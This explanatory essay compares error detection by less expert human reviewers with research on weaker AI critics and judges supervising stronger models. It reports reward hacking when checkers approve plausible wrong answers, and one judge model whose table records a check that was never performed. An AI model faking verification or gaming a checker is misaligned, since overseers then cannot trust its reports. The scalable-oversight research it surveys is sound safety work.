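*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The 142 evaluators were all successful researchers at the school, but only about a third had published on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what other evaluators thought.

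The researchers measured distance by comparing the library keywords for each proposal with those for the evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 1.10 or 0.86 points higher than the closest ones did, depending on the statistical model. This is a large effect, since scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between proposals and between evaluators. The effect didn't differ significantly between senior and junior evaluators.

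Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores because they noticed more of a proposal's weaknesses. That is plausible, but nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the lower scores could reflect a higher detection rate, a higher false alarm rate or both. The researchers did find evidence against rivalry as the cause. If rivalry were the cause, reviewers should have been especially harsh on the proposals closest to their own work, above all novel ones. Instead, scores rose steadily with the distance between the proposal and the reviewer's own work, and novelty made no significant difference to the pattern.

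Proposals that combined topics in very unusual ways got lower scores, and there was no sign that distant evaluators were more generous to them. This is bad news for anyone who hopes that outsiders will judge unorthodox ideas more fairly. Distant evaluators' scores also varied no more than the others', so an agency couldn't have used disagreement to identify the less informed scores.

### Knowledge and favouritism at the NIH

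Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) seem to be kinder to applicants they are close to. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, analysed 93,558 applications for the agency's main research grant and counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good researchers get more citations, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones.

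Li measured an application's quality by citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic around the time of the meeting. Rejected applicants often published such papers too, because proposals for these grants tend to describe nearly finished research.

In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points (about 0.5 in the published version), from an average of 21.4%. Most of this was favouritism, which helped good and bad applications alike. But these members also knew more. An application's chance of funding rose by 1.09 points for each extra 100 future citations if a permanent member had cited the applicant, and by 0.67 points otherwise.

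Li then simulated what would have happened if committees had treated these applicants like any others. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Citation counts leave out some of those harms. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li says that minority students or students from rural institutions may avoid a field that looks like a club.

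The two studies probably found different results on whether close reviewers are harsh or kind because closeness was defined differently in each. Li's close reviewers had already cited the applicant, which usually means they found the work useful. They also knew whose application they were reading, whereas the medical school's evaluators read anonymous proposals.

More recent evidence suggests that specialists' criticism is more reliable than their praise. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) examined 16,636 evaluations of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private research funder. Specialists' scores predicted the later publications and citations of funded projects, while scores from people with average or little knowledge of the topic did not. Evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence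 on decisions, but their scores were no more predictive. Specialists' low scores were generally accurate, but projects they rated highly often did worse than expected. The foundation didn't assign evaluators at random, and the researchers had to correct statistically for the missing outcomes of rejected projects.

Eminence in another field is a poor substitute for knowing the topic, but other evaluators may not discount an outsider's opinion. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators could change their scores after seeing other people's. Whether those people worked in a similar field made no measurable difference, but evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. A mistaken objection from an outsider may therefore do as much damage as one from a specialist.

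### Statistical referees

A statistical referee is an outsider to a paper's subject but an expert in its methods. Suppose a surgeon reports on 60 knee operations in 40 patients and analyses them as 60 independent cases. A statistician can see that this is wrong, because one person's two knees tend to heal alike. But the statistician may not realise that the surgeon also measured pain too early, when every patient still hurts.

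Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested what statistical referees add at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical referees. The researchers randomly chose about half to go to a statistical referee as well, and separately chose about half for which the clinical referees received a reporting checklist. Two evaluators scored each paper before and after review on 36 aspects of quality, for a total between 36 and 180.

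The 115 papers that completed the process scored 84.5 on average at submission. Papers without a statistical referee gained 4.5 points, or 4.7 with the checklist, while papers with a statistical referee gained 9.1 points, or 11.3 with the checklist. The statistical referee added an estimated 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7) and the checklist 0.9, which could be chance. The statistical referees improved the description of quantitative methods most, followed by clear reporting and study design.

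These scores don't measure how many errors the referees caught, since a paper can gain points by describing a weak design more clearly. Part of the gain may come simply from having a third referee, because the other papers didn't get an extra clinical referee. One of the two evaluators, Cobo, was a statistician and may value the same things in a paper as a statistical referee. But the evaluators didn't know which papers had gone to a statistician, and they guessed correctly only 61% of the time.

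Of the 39 statistical referees, 13 had medical degrees, so the trial partly tested people who knew both statistics and some medicine.

Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with another by the same team at the same journal. Across the 105 papers, adding a statistical referee raised final quality by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). We don't know whether statistical review would help as much at other journals, but many editors expect it to. In the survey *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, large majorities of the 71 respondents said that statistical review adds considerably to ordinary review, including in judging whether the conclusions fit the evidence.

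### The spreadsheet behind a paper on public debt

Readers find some errors only after publication. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted the post-war years of 20 advanced economies by government debt as a share of annual output. Average growth was −0.1% when debt exceeded 90%, compared with roughly 3–4% when it was lower. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper when arguing for spending cuts. It had appeared in an issue of conference papers that didn't go through the journal's usual refereeing.

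Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course assignment and couldn't do it from the public data. He asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it. In 2013 he and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published three main criticisms:

- The formula for the average covered only 15 of the 20 countries. One of the five it skipped was Belgium, which had 25 years of high debt and grew by 2.6% a year on average in those years.
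- The calculation omitted some early post-war years in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt and, on average, grew fairly fast.
- Every country counted equally, however many years of high debt it had. New Zealand's only remaining year was 1951, when output fell by 7.6%, and that single year counted as much as Britain's 19.

The table applies the corrections one after another, using the country averages from the critique.

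| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| With the skipped countries | 0.3% |
| With the omitted years as well | 1.9% |
| Also counting each year equally, instead of each country | 2.2% |

Finding the formula error required no knowledge of economics, since anyone with the file could click on the cell and see which rows it covered. But fixing it changed the average by only about a third of a percentage point. The omitted years and the weighting together mattered much more, and they are harder to judge from the spreadsheet alone. A reader has to know which data were reliable at the time, and whether 19 years in one country are much stronger evidence than a single year in another.

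Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but rejected the other criticisms. They said data were missing because their dataset still had gaps when they wrote the paper, not because they had left data out selectively. They defended equal weighting as a way to stop a few countries with long periods of high debt from dominating the result. They also pointed out that growth in the corrected figures was still lower at high debt (2.2%) than at debt between 60% and 90% of GDP (3.2%). None of this settles whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

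Herndon was a junior economist rather than an outsider, and he had two experienced co-authors. His case shows most clearly how much a less expert reader can depend on seeing the work behind a paper, because the published paper contained no formula to check.

### The equations behind the positivity ratio

In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to 1. They got this number from equations that Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified model of currents in a heated fluid. Losada had earlier applied the equations to the conversations of 60 business teams. By April 2013 the paper had 322 scholarly citations, so it would have counted as a success by a measure of quality like Li's.

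Nick Brown was studying part-time for a master's degree in positive psychology when he read the paper and doubted its mathematics. He investigated it with Alan Sokal, a physicist and mathematician, and Harris Friedman, a psychologist. *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2013) describes many errors, some of which take far more mathematics to spot than others.

| Problem | What a reader needed to see it |
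|---|---|
| Losada gave no good reason why these equations should describe emotions | Careful reading |
| The graphs imply that successful teams had between 10 and 50 times as much positivity as negativity, with wild swings in a single meeting | Some experience of meetings |
| The main constant was a count of statistically significant links between team members, so another significance level or team size would change it | Basic statistics |
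| The equations need quantities that change smoothly over time, and the articles describe no such data | First-year calculus |
| The simulation of average teams doesn't end in a repeating cycle, as the articles claimed | Knowledge of the Lorenz equations |

Anyone with a calculator can also trace where 2.9013 came from. The Lorenz equations have three constants, σ, b and r, and a steady flow becomes unstable when r exceeds

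σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1)

Lorenz used σ = 10 and b = 8/3 only as an illustration, and those values put the threshold for r at about 24.74. Losada and a colleague, Emily Heaphy, converted r into a positivity ratio with a formula that simplifies to (r − 17)/b, which gives 2.9013 at that threshold. If Lorenz had chosen b = 3, the same steps would have given about 3.2.

The critics could work from the three published articles without any private file, but they needed expert help. Brown could doubt the equations on his own, but the full critique draws on Sokal's knowledge. The critics also thank Colin Sparrow for comments on a draft and cite his 1982 work on the Lorenz equations. Like a statistical referee, Sokal was an outsider to the psychology but an expert on the part that was wrong.

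Other readers had noticed a problem earlier. Brown and colleagues quote a 2008 article in which Luoma, Hämäläinen and Saarinen wrote that the reasoning behind the equations was unclear. But the three were trying to connect Losada's work with their own ideas, and didn't conclude that it was wrong.

Fredrickson and Losada withdrew the mathematical model. Fredrickson replied without Losada in *Updated thinking on positivity ratios* (2013), arguing that other evidence still linked higher ratios, within limits, to better mental health. Brown and colleagues had objected only to the claim that the equations proved a universal threshold, not to measuring such a ratio. In *The persistence of wishful thinking* (2014), they also disputed the empirical evidence for any such threshold.

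### Why famous catches don't reveal the detection rate

We know about these two cases because the critics succeeded and the papers they criticised were influential. Many students must have read the debt paper or the positivity-ratio paper without noticing anything wrong, and nobody wrote about them. We therefore can't use famous cases to estimate how many errors outsiders miss.

Suppose 10,000 published papers each contain a serious error that an outsider could in principle spot. If outsiders find 1% of these errors, they catch 100, and if they find 30%, they catch 3,000. Either number is more than enough to produce two famous stories, so the stories are little help in judging which rate is closer to the truth.

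Famous cases also give a distorted picture of which errors outsiders catch, because a critique spreads most easily when readers can verify it themselves. They can check that a formula skips five countries. It is harder to draw attention to the fact that America's years of high debt were 1946–49, when output fell largely because wartime production had ended, since readers need some knowledge of history to see the problem and economists can argue about how much it matters.

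The cases also can't be used to estimate how often outsiders raise false alarms. Outsiders send journals and professors mistaken refutations too, and most of these are never published. Pollin later said he had at first assumed his student was wrong, which is usually a sensible assumption when a student claims that two eminent economists have made an elementary mistake.

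## Weaker AI models as critics and judges of stronger ones

AI developers have to check huge numbers of model answers, including during training, when a model earns a reward for each answer that a checker approves. If the checker approves wrong answers that look right, training teaches the model to produce more of them. As models improve, fewer people and fewer other models know enough to check their answers. Research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors is called scalable oversight. One hope is that a weaker model, or a person with a model's help, can still find faults in a stronger model's work.

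A weaker model can act as a critic or a judge of a stronger model's work. A critic writes objections. It can be useful even if it finds only one fault in ten, and the stronger model can test an objection before acting on it. A judge decides whether an answer is right, which is usually harder because approving an answer means saying that all of it is right. In a debate, two strong models argue in front of a weaker judge, which only has to settle the point they disagree about. If one debater claims that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can trace that one input instead of the whole program. Debate should therefore make judging easier, as long as the strong models raise the right point and the judge can check it.

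### Two results from 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to help people check code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to point out such bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human reviewers' 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

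But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could make it list more problems, but it then invented more too, the same trade-off as among the developers in the Berkeley experiment. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, presumably because they could recognise some of its bad objections. CriticGPT came from the same family of models as the model that wrote the code, so the human reviewer was the less expert party.

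In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge answers after either a debate or a "consultancy", in which one strong model argues unopposed for an answer. Debate led to better judgements than consultancy on every type of task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to defend.

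Debate had less of an advantage over a judge answering the question alone. It helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, since they could quote the evidence. In mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, the results were mixed.

### Debates about programs and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to problems that the judge can see in full. A strong model answered a problem and defended its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, argued for or against the answer based on its own assessment. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the defence. This is a fairer baseline than a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time, because the defender always argued for its own answer.

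The problems were 976 from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and complete a grid exactly. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most answers are right.

| Strong model | Judge | Problems | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Change in judge's score with debate |
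|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74%, 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, judges approved 7–10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers hardly any more often than before. The size of the gain depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, because that prompt improved its judge's performance without a critic.

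In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic did slightly worse than a judge that saw only the answer, and the smaller Qwen critic did 0.7 points better. These judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In the transcripts with correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had verified the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. Judges in the three successful pairs did so at least 91% of the time with a critic.

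Both problems occurred in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to tell these explanations apart.

An example in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, shows the difference that checking makes. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, but the program ruled out only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. With a critic, the judge learned the true minimum and tried three nodes with a total of three. It rejected the program because the smallest possible total for three nodes is five.

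In the other example, a program gave the wrong result for n = 0, and the critic correctly said so. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero, which the code didn't contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The table recorded a check that hadn't really taken place, as two signatures on a drug chart can.

In the successful pairs, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. The judges added very little, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic may be mistaken or misleading, and these critics were free to argue for whatever they had concluded.

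The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. When the researchers removed the later rounds of argument, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. One independent critique also takes much less compute than a full debate.

Later rounds may still help a judge that can't check the critique on its own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned from an AI judge's verdicts. To weaken one judge, the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. That judge's verdicts stayed more reliable during training when the author could answer the critic, and the trained model became more accurate. In preliminary tests with an ordinary judge, the author's reply made no difference.

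### Weak critics that suggest a direction

The critic in those debates was as strong as the author, but *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker critics. The critic can say that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking, without having to solve the problem or even locate the error. The strong model then works out what to change. This is the easiest of the jobs for a weaker model, because the strong model decides how to use the critic's remarks.

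In the main test, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised answers by Phi-4 (14 billion), and Phi-4 then revised them. The problems came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, for example about length or format.

The researchers also tested how much critique quality matters. For each problem, they picked one critique and used it for every attempt. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had earlier turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of the final answers was right.

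| Critique | Science, 1 attempt | Science, 4 attempts | Science, 16 attempts | Instructions, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 74.8% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new one for each answer | 52.0% | 77.3% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best | 51.5% | 80.3% | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random | 52.0% | 72.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst | 51.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The large gain over 16 attempts is partly an artefact of the measure. With four options per question, a model that changes its answer more often will land on the right one more often by luck. The gain is also useful only if someone knows which of the 16 answers to use. With a single attempt, the weak critic raised the science score by 1.5 points, or about three of the 198 questions. In a similar test on competition mathematics, a smaller Qwen model as critic raised the score from 71.7% to 75%, or two problems out of 60.

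Misleading critiques lowered the strong model's scores on the science questions. Over four attempts, it scored 6.6 points lower with the worst critiques than with none, and over 16 attempts they eliminated the whole benefit of revising.

On the instruction tasks, by contrast, even the worst critiques raised the model's score 10 points above its score with no critique. Much of that gain may therefore come from giving the model a second look at the instructions, whatever the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a strong model improves when it revises its answers without a critique, which would have settled this. Chance may also explain some of the differences between critiques. With a single attempt, there should have been only one critique to choose from, yet the scores on instructions still ranged from 68% with the "worst" to 74% with the "best".

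The researchers then used weak-model critiques to train the strong model. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful according to a rubric. The strong model learned to answer without a critique the way it would have answered with one. Its average score on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

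The filter limits what this result can show, because checking whether a revised answer is correct requires knowing the correct answer, and scalable oversight is for problems where nobody knows it. With only the rubric, some of the misleading critiques would presumably get through.

### Detection in medicine, law, science and code

Jin and colleagues measured whether answers improved, but not how many errors the critic found. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured detection directly in several fields, including Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. They collected worked solutions that experts had marked as sound or flawed, along with descriptions of many of the flaws. Models had to classify each solution as sound or flawed and, if it was flawed, identify what was wrong with it.

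| Material | Flaws that the best model identified | Flaws that human experts identified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| US law, sentence by sentence | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | not tested |
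| Mathematical and scientific theorems | 87% | not tested |

The best models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, matched or beat the human experts in most of these fields. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better. The human figures are rough, and the one for surgery is based on only 39 flawed sentences. Another model judged whether each description matched the expert's, and it may have favoured some styles of explanation.

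Both models and people did much worse on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them and human experts in 26%. Checking only a critic's verdicts would miss such mistakes, which matters for anyone who wants to use its explanations.

Weaker models' false alarm rates vary considerably between fields. The table compares Llama 3.3 70B, often the weakest model in the tests, with OpenAI's o3-mini.

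| Material | Llama: flawed solutions rejected | Llama: sound solutions rejected | o3-mini: flawed solutions rejected | o3-mini: sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 24% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science | 68% | 46% | 96% | 45% |
| Mathematical and scientific theorems | 85% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| Python programs | 64% | 29% | 98% | 3.5% |

On the science questions, o3-mini's record of catching flaws looks excellent, but it also rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. Llama had the opposite problem in medicine, where it approved almost everything. Even when it rejected a flawed medical answer, it usually gave the wrong reason, since it identified the real flaw in only 5% of them.

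### A worked case

With both rates we can estimate whether following a critic's objections would help. Suppose an author gets 5% of 1,000 Python programs wrong and follows every objection, and every right objection leads to a correct repair. By the earlier formula, p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f, the share of wrong programs after o3-mini's review is

0.05 × 0.022 + 0.95 × 0.035 = 3.4%

The review removes 49 of the 50 errors but introduces 33 new ones. With Llama as the critic, the share becomes

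0.05 × 0.356 + 0.95 × 0.291 = 29.4%

which is nearly six times as high as with no review at all.

If the author follows every objection, review reduces errors only when the share of wrong programs is above f/(d + f). That threshold is about 3.5% for o3-mini and 31% for Llama. Even o3-mini would therefore make a very good author's work worse. If only 1% of the programs were wrong before its review, following its objections would raise the share to 3.5%.

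This is close to the worst case for code, where authors can discard many false alarms by testing them. The science questions often have no such test, and the critics' false alarm rates on them were much higher.

### Detection when the author gets stronger

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that the share of errors a critic catches depends on which model made them, whereas the worked case assumes that the share is always the same. They had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

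The researchers used only problems that every author model had got wrong at least once, which largely rules out the explanation that stronger models simply make their mistakes on harder problems. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer and may share errors, which could have widened the gap in this example, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

This is probably because stronger models make fewer superficial mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. When they go wrong, they tend to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so every later step looks fine. Less expert human reviewers also seem to struggle to catch these integrative errors.

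Suppose, hypothetically, that the weak author is wrong 40% of the time and the strong one 10%. Given the formula and detection rates above, objections would do the weak author more harm than good if the checker's false alarm rate exceeded 45%. For the strong author, the limit is about 2%. It is lower because better authors leave fewer errors, and those errors are harder to find.

A better checker doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping only the answers that a checker approved. When a strong model had written the answers, filtering with GPT-4o improved the results only slightly, and hardly more than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

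Problem difficulty affected false alarms more than detection. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems their own answers were more often wrong, which led them to reject sound work. Such mistakes appeared in 39% of the false alarms on hard problems. This may also be why o3-mini rejected so many sound solutions to graduate-level science questions.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 question the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers, one doubtful claim at a time. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without Sonnet changing them, and 84% of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. More than half of the rest were therefore still right, so Haiku's doubts are a good reason to have a person check an answer but a poor reason to overturn it.

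When weaker pairs of models answered Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level academic questions, the accepted answers were sometimes no more accurate than the rest, or even less so. Sedoc and colleagues attribute such failures to checkers not knowing enough to tell a good defence from a bad one. A developer can discover this only by testing the checker on equally difficult questions with known answers.

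The test should also use the kinds of errors the critic will need to catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent on random errors but miss those a particular author tends to make, so developers should measure it on that author's own mistakes. By this standard, the expert-written flaws in the science part of FindTheFlaws may be a poor guide to how well a critic would do on a stronger model's work.

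### Invented facts and missing steps

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, compared two kinds of planted error in solutions to school-level word problems. One version of each solution lacked a necessary step, and another contained a made-up fact. Four small models (2 to 26 billion parameters) judged whether the answer followed.

| Judge | Objected to intact solutions | Objected to a missing step | Objected to an invented fact |
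|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

Only the largest judge treated the two errors differently, and it was much better at noticing invented facts than missing steps. A judge can check an invented fact against the problem, but to notice a missing step it has to reconstruct the argument. The judges were asked whether the answer followed, not whether the solution was complete. If a reader could easily fill in the missing step, approving the solution was reasonable, so the low rates in the missing-step column overstate the judges' weakness.

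A model can also miss a wrong number in reasoning it is asked to continue. When Madiraju changed a value in the middle of a chain of reasoning and asked Gemma-4-E2B to carry on, the model flagged the problem only 34% of the time, although it could have checked the value against the question. It reached the right answer 35% of the time when the change came late in the reasoning, compared with 98% when the value was missing, because it had to work out a missing value but could continue with a wrong one.

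## Where AI critics differ from less expert people

Weak AI critics seem to struggle with much the same errors as junior reviewers, the ones they can see only if they understand the whole problem. But unlike a junior reviewer, an AI critic has usually learned from much the same text as the model whose work it reviews, and it has no career to protect. Developers can also run many copies of the critic cheaply, or train the other model on its verdicts.

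### Shared errors between models

Nurses and doctors train in different schools and do different work, so a nurse may catch something that doctors tend to overlook. But language models learn largely from the same books and websites. If an AI critic has the same misconception as the model it is reviewing, it will probably approve the resulting errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more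 accurate models even when they came from different companies.

Suppose a judge reviews each answer by solving the question itself and approving the author's answer if the two match. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on half of the questions the author got wrong. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge approves 30% of the author's errors. If they matched only by chance, it would approve 17%.

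People share errors too. Exam writers choose tempting wrong options, so two students who both fail a question would pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues didn't give people the same questions, so we can't tell whether models share more errors than a nurse and a doctor do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The researchers therefore calculated

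(a − e)/(1 − e)

where a is how often the two models agree and e is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. The result is 0 for models whose errors are unrelated and higher for models that make similar mistakes. Among 130 models, more capable ones had more similar errors, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers.

Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and scores remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

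A judge that is weaker than the author also underrates the author's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself and underrated those more accurate. It marked right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself, which is also why checkers in the earlier tests rejected sound work on hard problems.

More recent work suggests that adding models helps less than pairwise comparisons imply. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models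 that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Choosing a critic from another developer may not help much. On Chen's mixed set of questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the gap almost disappeared. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

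Still, models do learn different things, and a larger model can learn from a smaller one. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' errors differed more. But the smaller models had already been trained on each task and started out more accurate than the larger ones. They were arguably the experts on those tasks, so the result only weakly supports using a critic less expert than the author.

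Nearly all of these studies compare the answers models give, not the errors they miss when reviewing. A model might answer a question wrongly but still notice an error in someone else's solution to it. The errors critics miss could therefore overlap less than these figures suggest.

### Deference to the author

An AI critic has no supervisor to offend, so it has one less reason to stay silent about an error. On the invented ward described at the start, a critic that noticed no more than the nurses but mentioned everything it noticed would raise the detection rate from 42% to 60%. However, a critic that objects readily may also drop its objection as soon as the author replies.

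Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how easily eight models gave up an answer. They collected multiple-choice questions on which the tested model disagreed with another model, and the tested model was right about half the time. Then either a user challenged the tested model with the other model's answer in the next turn of the conversation, or the tested model saw both answers side by side and had to choose the better one.

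The models adopted the rival answer more often when a user presented it as a challenge. They were more likely to do so if the challenge included detailed reasoning, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual remarks also swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the remarks offered little or no justification.

This matters for AI authors as well as critics, because an author that accepts objections too easily lets mistaken ones introduce errors. A simple precaution is to have a fresh copy of the model compare the answer and the objection side by side, instead of asking the author whether to change the answer.

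AI referees have shown similar weaknesses. In tests on real conference submissions, *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that two models yielded to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. Although they have no careers to protect, the models also favoured papers from prestigious institutions.

But a critic can wrongly approve something for reasons other than deference. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), one model graded a draft and another checked the grader's claims. The checker wrongly accepted a claim 1,310 times in the main experiment. Only 66 of these came from set-ups where deference was a plausible cause. In the other set-ups, the checker also rejected sound claims, which deference can't explain. It seems to have compared the labels on the fields of the text without working out what the text referred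 to, and instructions to be bolder wouldn't fix that.

### The person who reads the critique

In many proposals for supervising AI, a person makes the final decision with a model's help. An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues supported this idea. People who discussed difficult questions with a model answered more of them correctly than people or the model did alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and offered a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This would make sense if people answered on their own when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the model's answer. A person and a model can do better together than either alone in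 this way, even if the person never judges the model's arguments, but the advantage shrinks as models become able to answer nearly every question the person can.

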